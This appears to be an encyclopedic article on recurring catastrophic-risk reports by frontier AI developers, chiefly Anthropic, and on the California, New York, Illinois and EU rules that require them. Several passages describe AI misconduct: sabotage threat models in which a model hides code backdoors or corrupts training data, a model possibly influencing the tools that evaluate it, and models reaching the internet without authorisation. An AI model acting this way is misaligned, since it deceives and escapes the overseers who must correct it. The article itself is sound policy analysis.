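# Periodic risk assessment reports for frontier AI models: reporting windows, content and the case for recurring disclosure

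## What a periodic risk report is

A periodic risk report is an AI developer's scheduled assessment of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The developer describes what its most capable models can do, what safeguards surround them, how much risk remains, and why it continued to develop and deploy the models despite that risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first such report in February 2026 and its second in August. California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also require recurring reports, in different forms. Unlike earlier safety documents, which came out when a company released a model or when something had gone wrong, a periodic report is due even if neither has happened.

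### Frontier developers and the life of a model

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers define them by the computing power used in training and reserve the heavier duties for companies above a certain revenue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists only twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

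A model reaches the public in stages. The developer first pre-trains it to predict text across an enormous body of data, then trains it further, largely by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. The company's own staff and systems then use the model, a stage called internal deployment, before the developer releases it to customers. Anthropic's staff had Claude Opus 4.6 before customers did, and by the time of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the company was using it for research, training other models, security and its own safeguards, in some settings without a human operator.

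A model in that position can affect its successors, since it may write code that trains them or produce part of the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. Some models are only ever used internally. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic means to keep it for its own staff and systems.

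Companies can also make decisions about risk before pre-training begins. Anthropic delayed pre-training one frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company wanted time to improve its own security and the model's alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits the values its makers intend.

### What "catastrophic" means here

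Periodic risk reports cover a narrow range of harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for severe risks, gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and, where statutes define the term with specific thresholds, addresses those definitions in separate compliance documents. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns in company policies, and several companies also include loss of control.

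Weapons uplift is the help a model gives someone trying to make a weapon, beyond what that person could manage without it. Anthropic distinguishes two cases by who gets the help. In the first, people with no more than an undergraduate science degree could make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. In the second, a well-funded team could develop a new one because the model substitutes for a kind of specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic has in mind harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse in this second case.

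AI models could let attackers automate or strengthen cyberattacks, for instance against critical infrastructure. METR listed cyber operations among the threats in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but the company has not made them a core subject of either risk report. thezvi calls the omission odd but acknowledges the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves.

Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it and they fail to stop it. Anthropic's version focuses on sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an important organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by hiding a backdoor in its code or corrupting the data that will train a later model. The concern is that such an act could make a catastrophe much more likely, even if none follows immediately. Anthropic gives a proportional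 increase of 50 percent or more in its likelihood as an illustration.

Automated AI research differs from the other risks because research is not harmful in itself. The fear is that if AI systems do the work of AI researchers, all the other dangers may arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them, and the balance of power between countries may shift abruptly. Anthropic has set two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is that its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in pace and automation is a plausible cause.

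A threat model is a specific route of this sort from a model to serious harm. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

### Four kinds of document

Frontier developers publish several kinds of safety document. The documents overlap in content but differ in subject and in what prompts developers to write them.

| Document | Subject | When it appears |
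|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's rules and plans for severe risks | At adoption, and again at each revision |
| System card | One model: its abilities, tests and safeguards | With the model's release |
| Incident report | One event, or a few related ones | After the event comes to light |
| Periodic risk report | The developer's models and safeguards as a whole, at a given date | On a schedule |

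Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework that sets out which abilities would call for heavier protection and what protection the company plans to provide. Test results for particular models appear elsewhere. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Only part of the policy binds Anthropic, since it also includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. A public roadmap of safety goals accompanies the policy, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic also treats these goals as "no hard commitments".

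For example, Anthropic (2026) wrote a single system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are two configurations of one new model. Anthropic corrected the card after release, on 25 June 2026, changing the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document, but the card still covered only that model.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic published an incident report about three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company explained a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and that a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had then let the models reach the internet. Such a report covers a failure and need not estimate the company's overall risk.

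In February, Anthropic listed the ways its periodic risk report went beyond its system cards. The report assesses safeguards as well as models, covers models that only the company's staff use, and judges the overall level of risk from each threat. Anthropic also weighs risk against benefit, and in February it concluded that its development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", reasoning that they kept the company in a position to do useful things. Most of the evidence on capabilities comes from the system cards, so the two kinds of document share many test results.

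### From frameworks to recurring reports

The periodic report grew out of safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. It used if-then commitments, under which the company would adopt stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

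A framework commits a company to run tests, but outsiders still need a way to learn the results, and system cards became the usual one. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed wider disclosure in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, so that policymakers would have an up-to-date picture of the risks.

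Anthropic first went beyond the system card in 2025. In May, when it activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, it produced a Safeguards Report that it has since described as a "proto-Risk Report". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which followed on 28 October, as practice for writing an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic's policy at the time required such a case once a model crossed a threshold that none had yet reached. Anthropic had never prepared a complete one and knew of no other developer that had.

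Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because they wanted to describe the level of risk without claiming that it met any target. A safety case, by contrast, is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which implies a standard to meet. They rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible. An internal team and METR each reviewed the pilot, and both endorsed the rating but doubted some of the argument and evidence behind it.

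Anthropic's (2025) report took a long time to draft and relied mostly on evidence from before 20 August, almost ten weeks before publication. It focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when the work began, and covered later models only briefly.

The next such document, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, also covered a single model. It came out on 11 February 2026 and ran to 53 pages, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Thirteen days later Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy, which required risk reports every three to six months, and presented the first one at the same time. The sabotage chapter of that first periodic report follows the argument of the single-model report almost heading by heading, and the report adds chapters on automated research and on two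 kinds of chemical and biological weapon.

Anthropic has continued to publish single-model analyses between its periodic reports. It published the *System Card* (2026) and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its current policy calls for an extra analysis of this sort, called an off-cycle update, when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

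The second periodic report, which runs to 186 pages, appeared on 14 August 2026. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also describes changes to the policy since February, including one about the date up to which a report must be complete. Outside reviews of single chapters have appeared some months after the reports. METR (2026) published its review of the February chapter on automated research in May, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August chapter on misalignment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

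### Dates and leftover risk

Four terms pin down what a report covers and what its ratings refer to.

- The coverage date is the date as of which the report claims to be complete.
- The reporting window is the stretch of time whose models, events and decisions the report covers.
- The lookback is the part of the report that reviews what has happened since the previous one.
- Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has taken its safeguards into account.

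Anthropic's August report had a coverage date of 15 July, thirty days before publication, the longest gap Anthropic's policy allows. Its reporting window ran from February to July, according to the summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic left the review of past decisions out of the February report and deferred it to future reports, because the February report was the first under the policy. Each later review must cover changes to Anthropic's safeguards, certain internal deployments made between reports, and roadmap goals that Anthropic changed or missed.

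Residual risk can be low for different reasons. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not yet able to help a well-resourced team produce a novel chemical or biological weapon, and the only mitigation it listed for that threat was to keep monitoring the model's capabilities. For known weapons it relied on barriers, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. A low rating that depends on barriers is valid only while they work. In August Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not been running on its contractors' chats for eleven months, up to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

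## Why report on a schedule as well as at each release

Developers already publish a system card when they release a model, so the easiest way to get more disclosure from them would be to ask for more in the card. In August 2025 Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, considered that option and argued against it. He writes for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and would rather have companies report about once a quarter or, failing that, within a month or so of a release. The case for a schedule, as he and others have made it, rests on four claims:

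1. A model can do harm before its release, or without one.
2. A release deadline rushes the assessment and gives the company a reason to thin it out.
3. Risk depends on the whole company's safeguards and on how it uses AI, and not on one model.
4. A series of reports lets readers compare one date with another.

None of these arguments is a reason to abolish system cards. Anthropic kept them, and thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's risk reports supplement the tests and cards at each release.

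### Harm before release

AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* argues that AI, unlike most products, can pose a serious risk before it goes on sale, during development and testing. Once a company has trained a model, an intruder can steal its weights, the numbers that make it up, before the model is released. The company may also use the model internally, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could sabotage that work, including safety research. Greenblatt argues that the company's staff have very likely been using such a model for a while by the time customers get it.

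He thinks that most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal deployment. This judgement fits sabotage and theft better than misuse by customers, which cannot start until customers have access. But there is a precedent for regulating what happens inside a developer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that biosecurity rules cover research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested.

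Rules that apply only at release also miss models that companies keep internal. Anthropic's internal Model 2, for example, has no release for a system card to accompany. Greenblatt is most concerned about internal models being more than a year ahead of public ones, measured at the 2025 pace of progress. Secrecy or AI systems that speed up AI research could cause such a gap. One reader of his post added that heavy requirements before release might discourage companies from releasing their models at all.

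Greenblatt concedes that a scheduled report can still come too late. If a company's staff start using a new model the week after a reporting window closes, outsiders may not learn of it for months, and by then the harm may have happened. Companies could instead report before each internal deployment, or before training, but he expects that to make the rush worse. The details would also get more complicated as training and internal use become more complicated, and companies would resist publishing facts about models they have not yet released.

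Greenblatt proposes that companies keep a buffer by preparing for models as capable as they have a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six. Under a schedule, a company in effect uses its results on an earlier model as evidence about a later one. Suppose it shows in March that its safeguards would hold against models somewhat more capable than its current one, and by June it has trained a better model but published nothing about it. The safeguards still suffice if the improvement is smaller than the margin it demonstrated in March. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's previous policy relied on the same logic, since the company decided what security a model needed only when it was about to release it.

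The buffer works only while progress is fairly slow and continuous. If AI systems automate AI research, or someone finds a new paradigm, models could outgrow the buffer well before the next report, and companies would have to report more often. Anthropic's February threshold for automated research is double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. At that rate, a buffer that would have lasted six months at the earlier pace would last three.

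There are already some signs that scheduled reports may lag behind AI development. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, says Anthropic's releases were only a month or two apart in early 2026, so even a quarterly report may have to cover several new models. Charnock and colleagues cite an average fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff from using Claude Mythos Preview, although this need not mean that AI progress itself is four times as fast.

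For some threats, companies may never have been able to keep safeguards six months ahead of their models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's third policy, defended it in a personal essay, Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years their models would become capable enough to need protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development or drastically slowing it. If he is right, the most a company can do in a scheduled report is disclose that it cannot keep a six-month lead in this area.

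Companies can shorten the delay by adding triggers between reports. Greenblatt suggests requiring the next quarterly report to cover any internal model that is more than trivially ahead of the public ones in capability and has been in use for longer than a set period. Anthropic's February policy was quicker, at least on paper. It required the company to publish a discussion of how an internal model changed its analysis within 30 days of determining that the model was in scope. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

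### What a deadline does to the work

Companies are in a hurry to release models, and each release already involves many steps. Greenblatt expects them to finish any work required before release on time, even if its quality suffers. If a new safety analysis becomes a condition of release, safety researchers will rush it and lose time they could have spent better.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, Anthropic disclosed there that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tools that measure it. The commentator Peter Wildeford counted this among his main concerns, according to thezvi, who also complained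 that outside testers had only days. This is evidence of haste at one company in one release. It does not establish that the haste led to a wrong conclusion, and thezvi thought he would probably have been comfortable with the release after proper testing.

The consequences of a finding can also put pressure on authors. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the abilities in question, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments. He expects it to be easier to be honest in a risk report, because the report has no standard to meet. A reader on Redwood Research's blog doubted that writing a "risk report" instead of a "safety case" would much change what people write. Karnofsky is defending a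 policy that he largely designed, and his argument has the uncomfortable implication that authors can be frank about high risk partly because the finding no longer forces the company to stop.

A scheduled report also has a deadline, but missing it does not delay a product release, so fewer people in the company have a reason to rush the report.

Scheduled reports, however, take up staff time, including that of people who would otherwise be making models safer. Karnofsky favours the reports but warns that safety-minded employees often do the work that safety policies in general create, and that compliance can crowd out their real priorities. Companies still have to produce system cards, so scheduled reports add to their work. Bommasani and colleagues respond to concerns about this kind of burden by noting that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so sharing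 it takes little extra work. That argument is more convincing for test results than for a 186-page document that uses those results to justify a risk level.

A better defence from Karnofsky is that some of the writing is itself safety work. He helped write Anthropic's Safeguards Report of May 2025, and he recalls that collecting the facts from across the company in one place put his team in a much better position to see where the biggest weaknesses were and which parts of the argument mattered most.

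### One company, many models

A company can become more dangerous between releases without changing any of its models. Karnofsky lists some of the tasks that maintain Claude's defences against weapons misuse. Teams have to build classifiers into production systems and update them as those systems change. They also have to decide on customers' requests for exemptions and check that partners who offer Claude on other platforms run the same classifiers. A lapse in this work can affect every model that depends on it.

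Anthropic's missing classifiers show both the use and the limits of scheduled reporting. Contractors' chats ran without the classifiers for eleven months, during which Anthropic issued the Opus 4.6 system card and its first periodic risk report. Neither could disclose the gap because the company had not noticed it, and having to write a scheduled report in February did not lead the company to find it. The August report gave Anthropic a place to disclose a failure unrelated to any particular model's launch.

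The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued along similar lines about regulation in general. It proposed that frontier AI rules should apply to companies based on their characteristics, such as whether their yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeds some amount. It also proposed that the rules should often cover a company's procedures and activities rather than focus narrowly on the properties of its models. If a report is about the company, the launch date of one product is a rather arbitrary time to publish it.

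Charnock and colleagues suggest that such a description could include the share of computing power for running models internally that goes to models doing privileged work such as AI research, how long those models run without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. These answers can change from month to month. Charnock and colleagues suggest putting them in a system card, but a developer would then update them only when it launched something.

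Rivals and attackers would also like to have this kind of information. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might reveal an original way of using its own models, or a new training run well before release. Details of safeguards could help adversaries or misaligned models evade them. If a company disclosed that it was moving much more computing power to internal use, competitors might speed up their own automated research.

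Most of the remedies give the public less detail than regulators or outside experts. Charnock and colleagues propose high-level public summaries, with sensitive details going to trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements or to regulators in private filings. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general facts about risks but give specific vulnerabilities first to those who can fix them. They also think the industry is so opaque that companies could disclose a good deal more before having to sacrifice security or trade secrets.

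Delaying the report is another remedy, and Greenblatt thinks a few months would probably be acceptable unless progress has sped up massively. But delay makes it more likely that the report will appear after the danger has arisen, so relying heavily on delay would weaken the reason for reporting on internal models.

### Comparing one report with the next

A single report gives a company's view of its risks at one date. With a second report, readers can check whether the company kept the safeguards it described in the first. Anthropic's February policy committed the company to keep its practices in line with each report, or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later report.

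Karnofsky has seen the expectation of a future report affect decisions before publication. After the Safeguards Report of May 2025, when someone proposed to loosen a classifier or grant an exemption, colleagues often objected that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". The company could still make the change, but someone would have to defend it in public. Charnock and colleagues cite Vinten and colleagues (2005), who found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Neither observation establishes how strong the effect is, because Karnofsky's is an insider's recollection and an auditor, unlike a reader of a company's own report, can look for problems the company left out.

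Comparison over time also requires reasonably stable measures, and these are hard to maintain in this field. Anthropic's announcement of its new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, whereas they now browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. New abilities bring new risks, and old tests stop being informative. Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks for tracking automated research, but caution that the most capable models may be close to the top of both. If scores level off in successive reports, they might then reflect the limits of the test more than those of the models.

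A series of reports can also help lawmakers. Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues propose rules that produce evidence. Developers would disclose what they know, outside researchers would get access to test the models, users and companies would report harmful incidents, and lawmakers would use the results to decide what else is necessary.

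Bommasani and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". They would trust developers because developers know the most about their own models, but verify what they report because companies have abused that position before. Tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the firms funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with between 63 and 83 percent accuracy, but the company kept describing such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves.

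These histories are good evidence that companies can hold information the public badly needs. They are weaker evidence for a schedule, because a firm that is willing to mislead can do so every quarter. Bommasani and colleagues draw much the same lesson from tobacco, writing that transparency is necessary but insufficient without independent checks. In their view, outside evaluators are more numerous and have more varied backgrounds than a company's own testers, and they are free from its commercial interests. Charnock and colleagues describe what such checks can add. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by reading reports, however frequent.

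Without that kind of scrutiny, recurring reports may become a formality. Karnofsky calls it "goodharting" when staff who think a requirement unreasonable satisfy its letter rather than its purpose. He admits that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces its risk reports to be good. He relies on outsiders to compare different companies' reports and embarrass the weaker ones, which can work only if other companies publish reports and enough people care about AI risk. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a related complaint from scholars about "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change. In response, Bommasani and colleagues propose setting clear standards for what companies disclose and planning in advance how governments will use the information.

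### Disclosure without a power to stop anything

Even an honest, well-checked report may change nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes this case against SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. ARI welcomes the law as a first step but thinks it would be badly inadequate as a national standard, mainly because a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under the law to reduce it.

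ARI identifies other gaps in SB 53. The law holds developers to their own commitments but sets no minimum for them, so a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also has no provision for emergencies. ARI proposes adding outside verification, standards that an agency can enforce and update, and legal authority for the government to respond quickly when a catastrophe is imminent.

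Voluntary reports have the same weakness. When Anthropic adopted its third policy, it gave up its general commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. In the comments on a copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change said the old approach had depended on governments turning company commitments into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. He said the new policy relied on transparency instead. His critics replied that a commitment a company can rewrite whenever it likes is not really a commitment. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies.

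ARI raises a serious objection to relying on disclosure, and changing how often companies report would not resolve it. A regulator with the power to order safeguards would still need to know what was happening inside a company between releases. Until such a regulator exists, recurring reports can reduce risk only by influencing people who already have some power over the company, such as its managers, staff, customers, investors and lawmakers.

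### What a release document does better

A system card has one practical advantage over a scheduled report because a company can hold back a product until the card is ready. The release deadline makes the work hurried, but it also ensures that the work gets done. The card is also available while the release decision is still open, or at least by the time the public can use the model.

For some threats, a model's release is the right time to report. If the concern is that an amateur will use a public model to make a known biological weapon, the danger begins or grows sharply on the day of release, and a report three months later is a poor substitute. Businesses that build on a model also need information about it from the first day. Bommasani and colleagues point out that these businesses may have to adjust their own safety practices to the risks the developer has found and the safeguards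 it has applied.

Companies also already publish system cards routinely. Greenblatt admits that it is convenient to add new requirements to this existing process, and that other arrangements may prove too hard to set up. He therefore expects more requirements to be added to the release process, and he does not say that this would clearly be a mistake.

Release documents are less suited to tracking gradual change. If a developer compares each new model only with the one before, small improvements can add up to a large one that it never reports. Anthropic's February policy avoided this by using the last risk report as the baseline for off-cycle updates, although Anthropic itself decided which new models were significantly more capable.

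## Which laws and company policies require recurring reports

Anthropic publishes its company-wide risk reports voluntarily. The recurring documents that laws and codes require are narrower. California and New York require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, the EU code requires developers to update their reports on individual models, and Illinois will require a yearly audit. A large developer active in all of these places will have to deal with several authorities on different timetables.

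### California's quarterly summaries

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The law has been in force since January 2026, according to the payments news site The Paypers (2026).

The law requires only large frontier developers to file recurring summaries. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including the original training run and any later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

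Each of these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The law does not require the office to agree and sets no maximum interval. A company could choose to file twice a year, and the state would presumably have to persuade a court that this schedule was unreasonable.

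The California Legislature also left some doubt about how much a company has to assess. Companies must summarise "any assessment", but the law does not clearly require them to carry one out every quarter. A separate provision partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. The summaries the office receives therefore depend largely on how often a company's framework calls for an assessment.

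The law's definition of catastrophic risk is broader than Anthropic's. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
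- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Cyberattacks are thus part of the Californian definition, although Anthropic has not made them a core subject of its risk reports.

The law also requires reports after certain events. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card containing the required information is enough. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. At least once a quarter, they must share employees' anonymous safety disclosures, and the company's responses, with officers and directors.

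If a large developer fails to send a compliant summary, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share.

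Bad publicity might deter a company more than a penalty of that size, but outsiders would struggle to notice a missed filing because the internal-use summaries are confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the legislature and governor with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the report need not cover the summaries.

### New York's version

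New York legislators amended their law to bring it closer to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical, apart from a few additional qualifiers in New York's. Both laws use the same computing threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited universities.

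New York's recurring duty is almost the same as California's. Both states require a large frontier developer to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In New York, though, the developer must request a different schedule and the state must agree to it, so a developer can't lengthen the interval on its own.

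New York's law also lets the responsible office pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. California's law expressly lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports, but it does not mention forwarding the summaries.

That office, which The Paypers calls the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers will pay for its work in proportional shares. They must also file a disclosure statement with their ownership and contact details and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. This filing is also recurring, but it doesn't cover what the developer's models might do.

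The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that kept missing quarterly deadlines could therefore face higher penalties than in California. It would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

According to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, enforcement begins in January 2027. New York has already opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January. It has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

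### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its thresholds resemble those in the other two states' laws, but it also requires someone outside the company to check compliance every year.

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming one, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The auditor needs demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and may not have a financial conflict of interest. It must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the act and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must post a redacted version and a high-level summary of the findings, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

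The public will thus get a recurring document that the developer did not write. The audit is more useful for checking whether the company did what it promised than for assessing risk, because an auditor could find that a company followed every step of a framework that still allows considerable danger. Readers of a self-written report usually have to take the company's compliance on trust.

In Illinois, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027, and they must publish a framework and commission audits starting a year later. Penalties are the same as New York's: up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one. They also apply to a company that fails to obtain an audit. The agency can charge $1,000 a day for failure to file the disclosure statement.

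### The six-month rule in the EU code

The European Union's rules centre on individual models. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose systemic risk, broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Companies can meet their duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance by other appropriate methods.

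A signatory prepares a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. In it, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include a serious incident or near miss, new tools that change what the model can do, and developments in testing that cast doubt on earlier results. If a signatory deliberately changes a model it sells, it must finish updating the report before making the changed version available.

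The code also sets a regular interval. If a model is among a signatory's most capable models on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) have not changed since the company last submitted a report.
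- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for each systemic risk that the company has identified.

The European Commission worded the first exception loosely. It wrote "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances", so a company might argue that it doesn't have to provide an update if even one of these has stayed the same. It seems more natural to require that all three stay the same, since new tools can make a model much more dangerous even if its underlying abilities haven't changed.

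The six-month rule may matter less in practice than it appears to. Anthropic's releases in early 2026 were only a month or two apart, and at that pace a model may no longer be among a company's most capable by the time an update is due. Its successor will need a new Model Report anyway. If a company keeps selling the same model but trains it further, the training may itself require an update. The fixed interval matters mainly when a developer releases slowly or overlooks the need for an earlier update.

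When the interval does apply, the signatory must repeat the full risk assessment, update the report, and add a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 more business days, provided it promptly supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

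The six-month rule does not cover models that a company never puts on the market, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2. It does cover some internal use, because a report on a marketed model must describe how the company uses that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. California's quarterly summaries directly address internal use, whether or not the model is on sale. A developer subject to both regimes would give European officials much more detail about its products, and Californian officials more regular reports on models it has not released.

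The code has no penalties of its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can enforce the underlying act from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. The act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that missed a six-month update would not automatically be fined, since it could still try to show that it had met its legal duties in another way.

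### Anthropic's policy, version by version

According to GovAI, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic added its recurring public report in a later version of its framework, and settled on the current interval after some trouble with a shorter one.

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models every three months. Version 2.0, in October 2024, instead required testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after pre-training, whichever came first. Anthropic explained that the three-month cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. It also disclosed that its most recent round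 had finished three days late and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

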